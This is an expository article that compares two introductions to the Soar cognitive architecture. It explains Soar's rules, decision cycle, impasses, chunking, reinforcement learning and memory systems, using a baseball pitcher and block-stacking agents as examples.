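# Two introductions to the Soar cognitive architecture: "A Gentle Introduction to Soar" and John Laird's "Introduction to Soar"

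## The two texts and the idea of a cognitive architecture

Soar is software for building intelligent agents, which are programs that take in a situation, pursue goals and act. It provides the parts of an agent that stay the same from one job to the next, mainly its memory systems and its way of making decisions. The developer adds the knowledge needed for a particular job, such as stacking blocks, steering a robot or playing a computer game. Researchers call this kind of system a cognitive architecture.

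Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, started work on Soar around 1980 with two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates the first version, Soar 1, to 1982. Soar's own project page counts from 1983, the year people began to use it.

### Where the two introductions come from

The older of the two introductions is *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996). It began as the opening talk of a Soar tutorial that Carnegie Mellon University offered its incoming graduate students in the autumn of 1993. Its running example is a baseball pitcher because the playoffs were in the news at the time. Jill Fain Lehman was a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. By then Laird had moved to the University of Michigan and Rosenbloom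 to the University of Southern California, whose Information Sciences Institute issued the text as a research report in May 1996.

The same text is also chapter 6 of a textbook, *An Invitation to Cognitive Science, Volume 4*. The book came out in 1998, according to its editors (Scarborough and Sternberg, 1998), but the report's title page has "1995. In press". Penn State's *Soar* page, an old FAQ, cites the chapter as 1996, and a library record for Osherson and Gleitman's *An invitation to cognitive science* (1995) gives a range from 1995 to 1998. The earlier dates probably come from people citing the chapter before it was out, and from a multi-volume edition that began to appear in 1995. The editors meant the book for graduate students and bright undergraduates, and assumed little specialised knowledge.

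An update followed in 2006. In *The Soar 9 Tutorial*, Laird (2012) refers readers to the "Gentle Introduction to Soar: 2006 Update" for the theory behind Soar. A reference list on the wiki host Fandom credits the update to the same three people.

Laird wrote the second introduction, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), alone. It explains what each part of Soar 9.6 does and how the parts work together. Laird recommends it as the first thing to read. The Soar project's background reading page also puts it first, ahead of Laird's 2012 book, and leaves out the *Gentle Introduction*. In a footnote, Laird wrote that he had no plans to publish the paper formally and would keep updating it. No later edition seems to have appeared. Soar's *Publications* page has entries into 2026 but still lists only the 2022 version, while the software has reached version 9.6.5.

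Neither introduction teaches the reader to program. Lehman and her co-authors write their sample rules in near-English and tell the reader that the exact format does not matter. Readers who want to build an agent do need the exact format, and the Soar Tutorial teaches it. The Tutorial assumes no knowledge of Soar or of programming and works up from a water-jug puzzle to an agent for the shooting game Quake. *The Soar User's Manual*, by Laird, Congdon and colleagues (2023), gives the complete operating details, including the syntax, every learning mechanism and the full set of commands. In the manual's introduction, the developers advise novices to try the Tutorial.

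### Newell's case for a unified theory

The 1996 text opens with Newell's complaint about cognitive science. Psychologists, linguists and others have each found regularities in how people behave. Readers easily understand "Without her contributions we failed", but most think "Without her contributions failed to come in" is ungrammatical. The second sentence is grammatical, and a comma after "her" would make it clear. Psycholinguists call such a sentence a garden path. Fitts's law predicts how long a person needs to move a pointer to a target from the target's distance and size. When people check whether an item was on a memorised list, the time they take increases linearly with the length of the list.

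Newell accepted these findings but objected to the theories that each discipline built to explain its own share of them. He called these microtheories, since each covered a small part of cognition and did not have to fit with the others. Lehman and colleagues compare the result to a jigsaw puzzle in which every discipline has cut up its own part of the picture in its own way, sometimes a part that another discipline has cut differently, so nobody can be sure that the pieces will fit together. But a single mind produces all this behaviour, so the mechanisms behind garden-path sentences and pointing, even if they differ, must be able to exist in the same head. Newell concluded that the only way to find out whether the pieces fit was to try to assemble the whole picture. He called the result a unified theory of cognition and proposed Soar as his candidate.

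If one mind does everything, the true theories of its various abilities have to be compatible, but the abilities need not all rest on the same handful of mechanisms. Language might run on its own machinery and problem solving on another kind, as Lehman and her co-authors acknowledge in a footnote. They chose to look for the smallest set of components that is common, as far as possible, to all cognitive behaviour, which was a bet about how minds work.

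The Soar group, whose members came from both psychology and artificial intelligence, also wanted their theory to be an account of mechanisms, stated both in prose and as a working computer program. In some other disciplines, a theory can be a set of equations or a narrative.

### Behaviour as architecture times content

The word "architecture" comes from computing. A computer's hardware architecture is the set of choices its manufacturer made about memory, processor, commands and so on. Lehman and colleagues point out that it makes more sense to ask whether a machine runs particular applications efficiently than whether it works well in general, because designers build different machines with different software in mind.

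"A Gentle Introduction to Soar" then applies the same idea one level up. Someone might write a book chapter in the word processor WordPerfect on a Macintosh. WordPerfect is content relative to the Macintosh, which could run many other programs, but it is architecture relative to the chapter, because it provides a fixed set of methods for writing any number of different documents. So whether something counts as architecture or content depends on the level at which one looks at it. The choice of architecture also makes some tasks easier than others. Someone writing a calculus textbook will want a program with commands for setting equations, which a person who only writes letters doesn't need.

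The authors condense this into a formula:

BEHAVIOR = ARCHITECTURE × CONTENT

The equation "behaviour = architecture × content" is not meant for calculation. The multiplication sign is apt because a product is zero if either factor is zero, and "A Gentle Introduction to Soar" insists that neither architecture nor content produces any behaviour alone. Soar without knowledge does nothing, like a word processor with nothing typed into it.

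An architecture embodies its designer's assumptions about the content it will have to process, so it amounts to a theory of what the many behaviours at the level above have in common. When the idea is extended from computers to minds, a cognitive architecture is, in the words of the 1996 text, "a theory of the fixed mechanisms and structures that underlie human cognition". The authors regard isolating this shared part as a large step from microtheories towards a unified theory, but only a step, because theories about particular abilities still have to be added as content.

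Following Newell, "A Gentle Introduction to Soar" lists six properties that cognitive behaviours have in common. Such behaviour is directed at goals, takes place in a rich and detailed environment, and draws on a large amount of knowledge. It uses symbols and abstractions, so a cook facing an unfamiliar ten-pound bird can think of it as a turkey, and can go on thinking about it after leaving the kitchen. It is flexible, as when a driver turns off to avoid a traffic jam, and it involves learning from experience. The paper acknowledges that there are other properties, such as self-awareness, and that the same behaviours could be sorted differently. Soar reflects this list in that its mechanisms make it easier to build agents with these properties than agents of other kinds.

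The pitcher, a hypothetical newcomer named Joe Rookie, shows what falls on the content side. To model him throwing his first pitch in the major leagues, a developer has to supply knowledge of

- the objects in the game, such as a base line or an inning
- events in general and particular episodes, such as how this batter did last time
- the rules
- the objectives, such as getting the batter out
- the methods for reaching them, such as throwing a curve ball
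- when to prefer one method to another
- the physical movements involved.

None of this knowledge is part of Soar. The same architecture, given different knowledge, should be able to model a student solving physics problems or a fighter pilot engaging an enemy plane, two of the authors' examples. When a model behaves as a person would, the behavior may be due to the architecture or to the knowledge a developer wrote for that task. One successful model is not enough to determine which, so evidence for the architecture has to come from many models that share it.

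### The definition in 2022

Laird's later definition also separates what is fixed from what varies, but it gives the fixed part a different purpose. He defines a cognitive architecture as "the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes, and applies an agent's knowledge" to produce behaviour, and contrasts it with an algorithm for solving one specific problem. Its purpose is to create AI agents whose abilities approach those of people, and he regards it as a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence. The 1996 text instead presented a theory of *human* cognition, as its title indicates.

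The change is in emphasis. Laird still describes Soar's structure as inspired by the human mind and invokes Newell's call for a unified theory, and Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom had already insisted on a theory that runs as a program. But the two definitions call for different tests. A theory of human cognition has to match what people do, including their errors and the time they take, while infrastructure has to support capable agents at a tolerable speed. Laird says that work on Soar has mainly focused on AI agents, although some researchers have used it to model human behaviour in detail. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) draws the same contrast with ACT-R, the other of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. He finds the two similar in structure and traces their differences to their primary goals, which are modelling human behaviour for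 ACT-R and building general AI agents for Soar.

Both introductions assume that a theory of mind can ignore neurons. Lehman and colleagues grant that their theoretical structures may be hard to see in a mass of brain cells, but reply that a book is also hard to see through a microscope focused on its atoms. Laird's version is a key hypothesis of Soar, that there are enough regularities above the neural level to capture what the human mind does. He commits to no particular lower level, only to an efficient and portable implementation. That implementation is written in C and C++, and people who build agents in Soar never work with its code.

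The architecture needs enough structure to make behaviour coherent and purposeful, but it must leave enough open for an agent to adapt, by learning, to its own tasks and surroundings. Laird considers this trade-off one of the hardest in the field. In terms of the 1996 formula, the designer must decide how much to build into the architecture and how much to leave to content. Any choice favours some uses over others, just as WordPerfect's designers could not please everyone. In the Tutorial, Laird warns that some computations, such as complex mathematics, are awkward to write in Soar and belong in an ordinary programming language. He expects Soar to suit autonomous agents that use large bodies of knowledge to pursue goals.

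### Rules, working memory and long-term memory

Developers give Soar knowledge mostly as if-then rules. The "if" part is a set of conditions, and the "then" part is a set of actions. The first rule in the Tutorial is, in English: if I exist, then write "Hello World" and halt. One of Joe Rookie's rules is roughly: if I am working on my pitch, and the batter is not out and is left-handed, then suggest a fast ball. The 1996 text calls these rules associations because each links a situation to a change in it.

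Soar checks the conditions of its rules against working memory, its record of the present situation. Working memory contains what the agent perceives, its goals and what it has worked out so far. The rules are in long-term memory. Lehman and colleagues explain the difference with a cup. The general knowledge that cups can hold coffee or pencils is in long-term memory, while the agent's belief that the cup on the desk now has coffee in it is in working memory. Filling that cup with pencils changes working memory but not the general knowledge about cups.

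In the actual program, working memory is a web of small statements, each with three parts: a thing, an attribute and a value. For example, one statement might record that block B1 has the colour blue, and another that B1 is on top of block B2. Rules can contain variables, so a single rule about blocks applies to every block the agent meets. Soar continually compares its rules with working memory. When all the conditions of a rule match, the rule "fires", meaning that Soar carries out its actions, which usually add something to working memory or remove something from it. The change may allow further rules to match. Joe's fast-ball rule cannot fire until another rule has noted that the batter is left-handed, but no one has to program that order. Soar has no record of the dependency and fires whatever matches. All the rules that match at a given moment fire in parallel, unlike the instructions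 in a C or Java program, which run in sequence.

An agent cannot read its own rules. It has access to them only through the changes they make in working memory when they fire, a property that "A Gentle Introduction to Soar" (1996) calls impenetrability. In that version of Soar, long-term memory consisted only of rules. Laird's "Introduction to Soar" (2022) describes a long-term memory in which rules form procedural memory, which holds skills, while separate stores hold facts and past experiences.

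No single rule determines what an agent does next. Joe may have one rule that suggests a fast ball and another that suggests a curve. Both can match at the same moment, but he can throw only one pitch. Soar chooses the pitch in a further process called the decision cycle.

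## How Soar chooses what to do: operators, the decision cycle and impasses

### Problem spaces and the goal context

Joe Rookie's pitch may lead to a strike, a hit or a home run, and each outcome calls for another choice, and so on through the game. Lehman and colleagues describe all behaviour as movement through a problem space, an idea that goes back to the earliest AI research. A problem space is the set of states and operators that an agent considers in pursuing a goal. A state describes the situation as features with values, such as a batter status of "not out". An operator is a unit of action or thought that changes some of those values. Joe starts in an initial state and tries to reach a goal state, which for him is any state where the batter's status is "out".

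To keep an agent from wandering through such a space at random, Soar's designers adopted the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that an operator will lead to one of its goals, it selects that operator. The principle covers only what the agent knows, so Joe can satisfy it and still throw a disastrous pitch.

The 1996 version of Soar kept track of all this in a goal context, a structure in working memory with four slots. In Joe's case, the goal is to get the batter out, the problem space is Pitch, the state includes the batter's name and the count of balls and strikes, and the operator is throw-curve. The problem space limits the options, so while Joe is in Pitch, Soar considers only kinds of pitch and ignores operators for fielding or doing the laundry.

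Soar uses the same four slots to act and to think about acting. If a robot Joe has knowledge of the physical movements, it throws the ball when it selects throw-curve. If the model has knowledge of how the batter has handled curve balls before, it can instead work out what would probably happen.

### Joe throws a curve ball

Soar changes the slots through the decision cycle, which in 1996 had two phases. In the elaboration phase, matching rules fire in successive waves. Some add facts to the state, and others create preferences, which suggest a new value for a slot or compare suggested values. When no more rules can fire, the decision phase begins, and a fixed procedure weighs the preferences and changes one slot.

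Lehman and colleagues give Joe eight rules, here slightly shortened.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Joe perceives that he is at the mound | suggest the goal of getting the batter out |
| a2 | that is the goal | suggest the Pitch problem space, starting with no balls and no strikes |
| a3 | Joe is using Pitch and perceives a new batter | add to the state that the batter is not out, and which hand he favours |
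| a4 | Joe is using Pitch and the batter is not out | suggest throw-curve |
| a5 | the same, and the batter is left-handed | suggest throw-fast-ball |
| a6 | Joe has both suggestions | rank throw-curve above throw-fast-ball |
| a7 | throw-curve is the selected operator | send the throw to the motor system and add "pitch thrown" to the state |
| a8 | the state includes "pitch thrown" and Joe perceives a hit | add "pitch hit" to the state |

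The model starts with nothing in working memory. In cycle 1 it perceives the mound, a1 fires, and Soar sets the goal. In cycle 2, a2 supplies the problem space and the initial state. (That makes three slots in two cycles, which does not quite fit the rule of one change per cycle.)

Cycle 3 begins when a left-handed batter, Sam Pro, comes to the plate. Rule a3 fires in the first wave and adds him to the state. This allows a4 and a5 to fire together in the second wave, suggesting two pitches, which triggers a6 in the third. No other rule matches, and the decision procedure selects throw-curve. The procedure works only with operators and the preferences among them, so it would choose between two chess moves in the same way.

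Joe has still not thrown anything. In the elaboration phase of cycle 4, a7 sends the command to the motor system. Sam hits the ball, and a8 records the hit.

If Soar had acted on the suggestions as soon as they appeared in the second wave, a6 would have come too late. Waiting until no more rules fire ensures that Soar chooses using all the knowledge it can retrieve for the situation. But Soar applies only one operator per cycle, however many rules fire, which limits how much it can do at once. Lehman and colleagues call this a cognitive bottleneck.

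### The decision cycle in 2022

In Laird's later introduction the cycle has five phases:

1. Input: Soar adds new data to working memory from perception and from its other memories.
2. Elaboration: rules describe the situation, propose operators and evaluate them, again in parallel waves.
3. Operator selection: the fixed decision procedure picks one operator.
4. Application: the rules for that operator carry it out.
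5. Output: Soar sends any resulting commands to the motor system and other modules.

Many rule-based systems, such as the ACT-R architecture, choose one rule to fire on each cycle, so a single rule determines both when to act and what happens. Soar instead chooses between operators, and it has separate rules for proposing, evaluating and applying each operator.

Laird's example is an agent that builds a tower of blocks in a particular place. One rule proposes moving a block to the table if it is on top of another block and has nothing on it. The rule fires once for each such block, so three such blocks produce three operators. A second rule rejects any move of a block that is already part of the tower. A third issues the motor command once Soar has selected a move. A developer who thinks of another reason not to move a block can add a rule for it without changing the others.

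Proposal rules create "acceptable" preferences, which make an operator a candidate. Evaluation rules create the others:

- "Reject" removes a candidate.
- "Better" and "worse" compare two candidates.
- "Best" and "worst" rate one candidate against all the rest.
- "Indifferent" means that any of several candidates will do, and by default Soar then picks one at random.
- Numeric preferences give the reward the agent can expect from an operator, which it can learn from experience.

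The developers' manual for Soar adds the preferences "require" and "prohibit", for operators that the agent must or must not select if it is to reach its goal. It also gives the order in which the decision procedure uses the preferences. The procedure first checks for a required operator, then collects the acceptable ones and removes those that are prohibited or rejected. Next, it drops any candidate that is worse than another, keeps only the "best" ones if there are any, and drops the "worst" ones if there are alternatives. If several candidates remain, it checks whether they are all indifferent.

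Because of this order, if one rule rates operator B as best and another rates A as better than B, Soar chooses A. The developers call this counter-intuitive, but argue that knowledge about how two operators compare should count for more than knowledge about one alone.

### What lasts and what disappears

Anything that an elaboration, proposal or evaluation rule adds lasts only as long as the rule's conditions match. Suppose a robot has a rule that proposes moving forward when the way is clear. When an obstacle comes into range, Soar withdraws the proposal, so the developer does not need to write a rule to delete it.

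The effects of application rules stay until another operator changes them. They have to, because carrying out an operator often destroys the conditions that allowed it. The Soar manual gives the example of a rule for placing one block on another, which requires the lower block to be clear. After the move, the lower block is no longer clear, and if Soar then withdrew the rule's effects, it would undo the move.

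Joe's rules can illustrate the difference between the two cycles, although Laird's paper doesn't use this example. Information about Sam Pro arrives in the input phase. In the elaboration phase, a3 describes him, a4 and a5 propose the two pitches, and a6 rates the curve as better. Soar then selects throw-curve. During application, a7 puts the command in the motor buffer, and the output phase sends it. Joe now chooses and throws in one cycle instead of the two needed in the 1996 version.

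"Pitch thrown" stays in working memory because a7 is an application rule. But a8 tests only a perception and a fact in the state, not the selected operator, so in the new scheme it counts as an elaboration rule. "Pitch hit" would vanish as soon as Joe stopped perceiving the hit. If Joe needed to remember the hit, the developer would have to write an operator to record it.

### What happened to the goal context

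Soar no longer has the goal context, described in the 1996 text as "the structure at the heart of the architecture". The decision procedure once chose goals, problem spaces and states as well as operators, but now chooses only operators. Soar used to store preferences in working memory. It now stores them in a separate memory, but copies the acceptable ones to working memory so that evaluation rules can test which operators are available.

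Goals no longer have any predefined structure. A developer can describe a goal in working memory or leave it implicit in the rules. In the Soar manual's blocks program, the goal exists only as a rule that halts the agent when the tower is complete.

In Laird's introduction, the term "problem space" appears only in the reference list, in the title of a 1991 paper by Newell. The developers still use it in the Soar manual, but to describe how a program is organised. Proposal rules propose an operator only when it is relevant, and the relevant operators define the problem space.

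These deletions change less in practice than they seem to. Joe's rules a3 to a5 already began by checking that he was using Pitch. In the new version, they could check an ordinary element of working memory instead of a special slot. In terms of the 1996 formula, the content now provides the goals and problem spaces that the architecture used to provide.

### When Joe cannot decide

Without rule a6, cycle 3 ends in an impasse, with two suggested pitches and no way to choose between them. Lehman and colleagues do not regard this as a flaw, because the model's knowledge is divided among problem spaces and Joe may know something useful that the Pitch context does not call up. Soar therefore creates a new goal of resolving the tie, with its own goal context.

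The architecture supplies only the goal, and the developer's rules must fill the other slots. An added rule, a9, suggests a problem space called Recall, in which Joe tries to remember how each pitch has worked before. Its initial state contains only the two tied pitches.

"A Gentle Introduction to Soar" gives Joe one memory, of a fast ball that led to a home run on a windy day with a left-handed batter. The memory is a rule, a10, that can fire only in the Recall space, because otherwise Joe would keep being reminded of old games while he was trying to pitch. The rule also needs the batter's handedness and the weather to be in Recall's state, so an operator called augment copies details from Pitch, one at a time and in random order.

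Once both details have been copied, the memory appears. An operator called evaluate now takes priority over further copying. Because the fast ball led to a home run, evaluate creates a preference for the curve, which breaks the tie. Soar also learns a rule from the episode, so Joe can skip these steps next time. One home run is weak evidence, but it is all Joe has, and the principle of rationality only requires him to use it.

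The catcher could also end the impasse by signalling for a pitch, because new information from perception can change the state in Pitch and lead to a preference there. Lehman and colleagues sketch a fuller model in which Joe would first have to interrupt his work on getting the batter out and select an operator for understanding the signal. He could then follow the catcher's advice directly, or return to his original task and weigh the advice against his memories.

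Even the goal "get the batter out" comes from an impasse. "A Gentle Introduction to Soar" explains in a footnote that its example is simplified, and that getting the batter out is really an operator in a higher problem space. Joe has no rule that can carry out this operator directly, so Soar creates a goal to work out how, and Pitch is the problem space for that goal. Every goal arises from an impasse except the topmost one, which exists from the start.

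### Types of impasse

Laird links impasses to the three kinds of knowledge about operators. Proposal, evaluation and application can each fail.

| Impasse | What has happened | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule has proposed an operator | Proposing new operators |
| Tie | There are several candidates and too few preferences to choose | More preferences |
| Conflict | The preferences contradict each other | Preferences that remove or require a candidate |
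| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next | Working out how to apply it, or waiting |

Waiting is the right response when nothing is missing and the action simply takes time, as when a robot's arm is still moving.

In the body of his paper, Laird counts three types of impasse, because he treats ties and conflicts together as failures of evaluation. In the glossary, he separates them and says there are "technically four". The detailed list in the Soar manual also has four, but it puts the two no-change impasses under one heading and adds "constraint failure", which occurs when rules require two operators at once, or both require and prohibit the same one.

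The two sources also define a conflict differently. In Laird's glossary, a conflict comes from clashing "best" and "worst" preferences. In the manual, it arises when operator A is better than operator B and B is also better than A, while two "best" operators produce a tie. This fits the manual's step-by-step account of the decision procedure, in which only the "better" and "worse" step can end in a conflict.

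### Substates, planning and breaking down tasks

When an impasse arises, Soar now creates a substate, a new state in working memory linked to the one where the agent got stuck. The original state becomes the superstate. The agent can look at everything in the superstate, and it proposes, selects and applies operators in the substate through the same decision cycle. If the agent gets stuck again, Soar adds another substate below. Perception and movement still go through the topmost state.

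When the superstate can proceed, Soar deletes the substate and keeps only the results, which are whatever the reasoning added to a superstate. This reasoning takes time, so an agent in a hurry can track how long it has spent and settle for a less than ideal choice, or even a random one.

Planning arises from ties between operators. In one of Laird's examples, a robot has to reach another room and can move to any of several adjacent rooms, but has no rules for choosing among them. In the substate, it imagines the result of each move. It can compare the results by their distance from the target room, or keep imagining further moves until it finds a complete route. This process produces different search methods, including the alpha-beta search used in chess programs, depending on what the agent knows about judging situations. Soar needs no separate planning module, but the agent must know what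 its operators would do.

Soar breaks down large tasks through the operator no-change impasse. For example, an agent may select a move-block operator without having any rule that moves a block directly. In the resulting substate, it selects pick-up and put-down. These are also too abstract to carry out directly, so each leads to a further substate with operators for raising, lowering, opening and closing the gripper.

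Hierarchical Task Networks, a common planning method, also break large tasks into smaller ones. But Soar has no stored structure that specifies the breakdown and no fixed sequence of steps. The agent selects each operator based on the current situation, and it can stop to plan or search its memory in between. This follows from a principle in the introduction to the Soar manual that an agent makes every decision by combining its knowledge at run time, and never locks decisions into a sequence it cannot interrupt.

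### When the world changes during an impasse

An agent working in a substate still has to notice changes around it, so the decision cycle continues at every level, starting from the topmost state. Suppose the tower-building agent is deciding which of several blocks to move, and a person takes away all but one. Soar withdraws the proposals for the missing blocks, selects the one remaining operator in the superstate, and deletes the substate along with any unfinished reasoning.

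Laird calls the impasse in this case "resolved". The Soar manual uses that word only for an impasse that the agent's own reasoning settles. It calls an impasse "eliminated" if outside events end it, such as a child throwing one of the blocks out of a window. Soar learns nothing from an eliminated impasse.

A change may also undermine the reasoning without ending the impasse. The manual describes an exploration robot that decides to travel to a distant place, partly because it has plenty of power. If the power then fails and the state where the robot made that decision is not updated, the robot continues its trip. In older versions of Soar, developers had to foresee every such case. Soar now records which facts in the superstates each substate's lasting conclusions depend on. If one of those facts changes, Soar deletes the whole substate, and the agent has to start that reasoning again. This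 discards sound conclusions along with unsound ones, but the developers report that finding the specific faulty assumption would take more computation.

### One mechanism for acting and for reflecting

An agent in a substate is reasoning about its own decisions. Laird cites MIDCA and Clarion as examples of architectures that use a separate module for this. Soar uses the same rules, operators and decision cycle at every level, so an agent that is stuck on a decision can plan, search its memory or do anything else it can do when it acts.

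In his comparison of ACT-R and Soar, Laird argues that ACT-R cannot do this as easily, because it selects and fires a single rule at each step. Soar divides the same step into proposing, evaluating and applying an operator, and can detect which of these has failed. The substate records the type of impasse, and the agent can use this to identify what kind of knowledge it lacks.

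## How Soar learns and remembers: from one mechanism to several

### Chunking as the only way to learn

Lehman and colleagues call the rule that Soar learns from Joe's tie a chunk, and the process that creates it chunking. In the 1996 version of Soar, only chunking could change long-term memory.

"A Gentle Introduction to Soar" reasons from the formula behaviour = architecture × content. Learning changes behaviour, and the architecture is fixed by definition, so learning must change the content. In the version of Soar it describes, that content was all rules, so whatever an agent learned had to become a rule. Soar never deleted a rule, so if an agent seemed to forget something, a newer rule was keeping an older one from firing.

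Soar created a chunk whenever work on an impasse produced a result, whether or not the agent meant to learn. Because chunking was the only route into long-term memory, the authors assumed that it underlies every type of human learning. Other styles of learning, such as reasoning by analogy, had to come from the agent's knowledge, with chunking storing the outcome. Researchers had already built Soar models that learned from instructions this way.

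### Where Joe's new rule comes from

Soar builds a chunk by working backwards from the result, which in Joe's case is the preference for the curve.

1. Rule a16 created the preference. It fired because two pitches were tied and Joe remembered a home run off one of them.
2. The tie came from the Pitch problem space, where rules had suggested both pitches.
3. The home run came from a10, Joe's hand-written memory, which fired because the batter was left-handed and the day was windy.
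4. The augment operator had copied those two details from Pitch.

The chunk, c1, includes only conditions that were already true in Pitch before the impasse. Its rule is to prefer throw-curve if Joe is using Pitch, both pitches are suggested, the batter is left-handed and the weather is windy. The home run is missing because it existed only in the Recall space. Sam Pro's name and the count of balls and strikes are missing because no rule on the path to the result tested them.

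Joe has nearly relearned a6, the missing rule that ranked the curve above the fast ball. He considers a fast ball only against left-handers, so the wind condition is the only real restriction that c1 adds.

Lehman and colleagues admit that c1 may well be an overgeneralisation. It applies to every left-handed batter on every windy day, even one who hits curve balls well, and it rests on a single home run. They describe chunking as deductive, because c1 follows from what Joe already knew. But that knowledge included a16, a weak rule under which one home run is reason enough to choose the other pitch, so c1 is weak too, even though the deduction is valid.

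The mistake would also be hard to correct. With c1 in place, the tie no longer arises, so Joe stops consulting his memories. A later home run off a curve ball would not change his mind. He cannot inspect or delete c1, so he would have to learn another rule that overrides it.

### Chunking in 2022

Laird describes the same backward tracing in terms of substates. Soar starts with the rule that created the result and looks at what its conditions matched. Anything that belongs to a superstate becomes a condition of the new rule. If something exists only in the substate, Soar goes back to the rule that created it and repeats the process. Soar also carries over tests to the new rule, such as whether one number is larger than another.

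Chunking can produce every type of rule that a developer can write, and the type depends on what was missing:

- If no operator was available, the agent learns a rule that proposes one.
- If it could not choose between operators, it learns an evaluation rule. When it broke the tie by planning, the rule stores the plan's conclusion, so it need not plan again.
- If it did not know how to carry out an operator, it learns an application rule.
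- In any substate, it can also learn elaboration rules, which add descriptions to the superstate.

In older versions of Soar, chunks were often too specific to be useful. Assanie reimplemented chunking, as described in a 2022 dissertation, to make chunks more general without making them wrong. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar developers' manual, compares the old and new chunking on an agent that does arithmetic. One of the old chunks works only when the top number contains the digits 5, 0, 0 and the digit under the last zero is 7. Soar 9.4 learned 1,263 rules like this one, while Soar 9.6 learns eight rules. The new counterpart of that chunk covers any column where the agent has to borrow across a zero.

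The old method recorded only the values that rules had matched. Assanie's method, explanation-based behaviour summarization, also records why they matched. Suppose one rule puts a digit in working memory and a second rule uses it. If both refer to the digit by a variable, Soar treats the two variables as one and puts it in the chunk, along with any limits on its value. If either rule specifies a particular digit, the chunk must specify it too.

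Laird writes that the new design guarantees correct rules, judged against the substate's own reasoning, and makes each rule as broad as it can be without covering cases it shouldn't. A chunk is correct in this sense if it always gives the result that the substate would have given, so a faithful summary of Joe's poor reasoning would count as correct. But the Soar manual lists cases where chunks can still be over-general. For example, a chunk cannot record that the agent's reasoning depended on something being absent from the substate.

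Chunking also requires the decisions in the substate to be deterministic. If an agent chose at random, it might reach a different answer next time, and a chunk would make the first answer permanent. In *Extending Learning in Soar*, Laird (2006) traced this problem to the arrival of reinforcement learning, which needs an agent to try different actions. Until then, chunking had relied on Soar's reasoning being mostly deterministic. Laird now hopes to let Soar keep chunks based on non-deterministic decisions once an agent has enough experience to make them probably correct.

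Joe's own example breaks this rule, because his augment operator copies details in random order. According to the manual, Soar discards a chunk if a random choice contributed to it, so Joe would no longer learn c1. (The same chapter lists only one filter against incorrect chunks in version 9.6.0, and it is for a different problem, so it is unclear how strictly Soar enforces this.)

Chunking is now off by default. Developers can turn it on everywhere or only in chosen states, although they describe the second option as a practical aid, not part of the theory. Chunking does not seem to be off because it is slow, since Laird reports that in Assanie's tests chunks saved far more time than they took to create.

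### Reinforcement learning

Chunking preserves conclusions an agent has reached by reasoning. But an agent can learn some things only through repeated trials, such as the best speed for a robot to approach an object. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards that follow them.

Soar stores what it learns this way in the numeric preferences of special rules, called RL rules. Each one tests for a proposed operator and gives it a number. The sum of an operator's numbers is its Q-value, the reward that the agent expects from choosing it. After the operator has been used and Soar has selected the next one, the Q-value changes by

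δ = α [ r + γ Q(next) − Q(current) ]

Here r is the reward received, Q(current) is the value of the operator just used, and Q(next) is the value of the next operator selected. The discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α limits how much a single experience can change the estimate. The expression in brackets is the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect.

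Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the manual, works through an example with the default settings, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. Two rules give operator O1 the values 2.3 and −1, so its Q-value is 1.3. Soar selects O1, receives a reward of 1.0, and then selects O2, which has a Q-value of 0.5. The change is

δ = 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045

Soar divides the change equally among the rules that contributed to the Q-value. Each of the two rules gains 0.0225, so their values become 2.3225 and −0.9775, and O1's Q-value rises to 1.345. This method is called Sarsa. Developers can instead choose Q-learning, which replaces Q(next) with the highest Q-value among the operators available next, regardless of which one Soar selects.

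Numeric preferences matter only when the agent's other preferences leave the choice open. A developer can therefore give the robot a rule against collisions from the start and have it learn only its speed and turning by trial and error. Laird argues that this makes learning faster and safer.

Soar has no built-in rewards, so the agent needs rules that define what counts as a reward. These rules need some care because Soar does not track which rewards it has already counted. A reward that stays in working memory for three cycles is counted three times.

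The number of RL rules can also become very large. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with four moves from each would need four million rules if each move from each square had its own rule. Soar can instead create them from a template as the agent reaches new squares, although the developers warn that this becomes slow in long runs.

Chunking can also create RL rules, with starting values that come from the agent's reasoning. Such a rule would suit Joe better than c1. The home run could give him a mild preference for the curve, and the results of later pitches would strengthen or reverse it.

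### Semantic memory

A rule retrieves knowledge only when its conditions match. An agent may need the same fact in many different situations, and a developer cannot foresee them all. Keeping every fact in working memory would solve this, but the computation needed to match rules rises steeply as working memory grows. Soar therefore has a separate semantic memory for facts, such as the layout of a building or the meanings of words.

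To retrieve a fact, the agent puts a partial description, called a cue, in a buffer in working memory. A robot might search for a room that contains a trash can, and Soar would return everything it has stored about one such room. The robot could also find the trash can by its colour or brand.

Laird writes that Soar returns the best match to the cue. The Soar manual's chapter *Semantic Memory* specifies that a fact must match every part of the cue, and that if several do, Soar returns the one with the highest activation. By default, this is the fact the agent stored or retrieved most recently, but developers can turn on two other, more elaborate measures of activation.

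Base-level activation combines how recently and how often the agent has used a fact. In essence, it is

log (t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + …)

where each t is the time since one use of the fact and d sets how fast the effect fades. Soar keeps the times of the ten latest uses and estimates the contribution of the rest. Spreading activation favours facts that are linked to whatever is in working memory. An item passes on 90% of its spreading activation by default, divided among the items it links to, so the effect weakens with distance.

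Laird illustrates base-level and spreading activation with the word "bank". If an agent has recently been thinking about financial institutions, base-level activation favours that meaning. If the agent is canoeing down a river, the concept of a river spreads activation to the riverbank meaning. According to Laird, the two measures together model how people retrieve facts.

Soar does not store facts in semantic memory automatically. Developers can load facts from an existing source such as WordNet, a database of English words, and the agent can store them with a command, but it needs a rule that determines which facts are worth storing. If the agent retrieves a fact and changes it in working memory, the stored version stays the same until the agent issues another store command.

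### Episodic memory

Lehman and colleagues wrote a10 by hand because they considered episodic memory too complex to cover. Soar now stores episodic memories itself by taking a snapshot of the topstate at the end of each decision. The topstate includes what the agent perceives and is doing.

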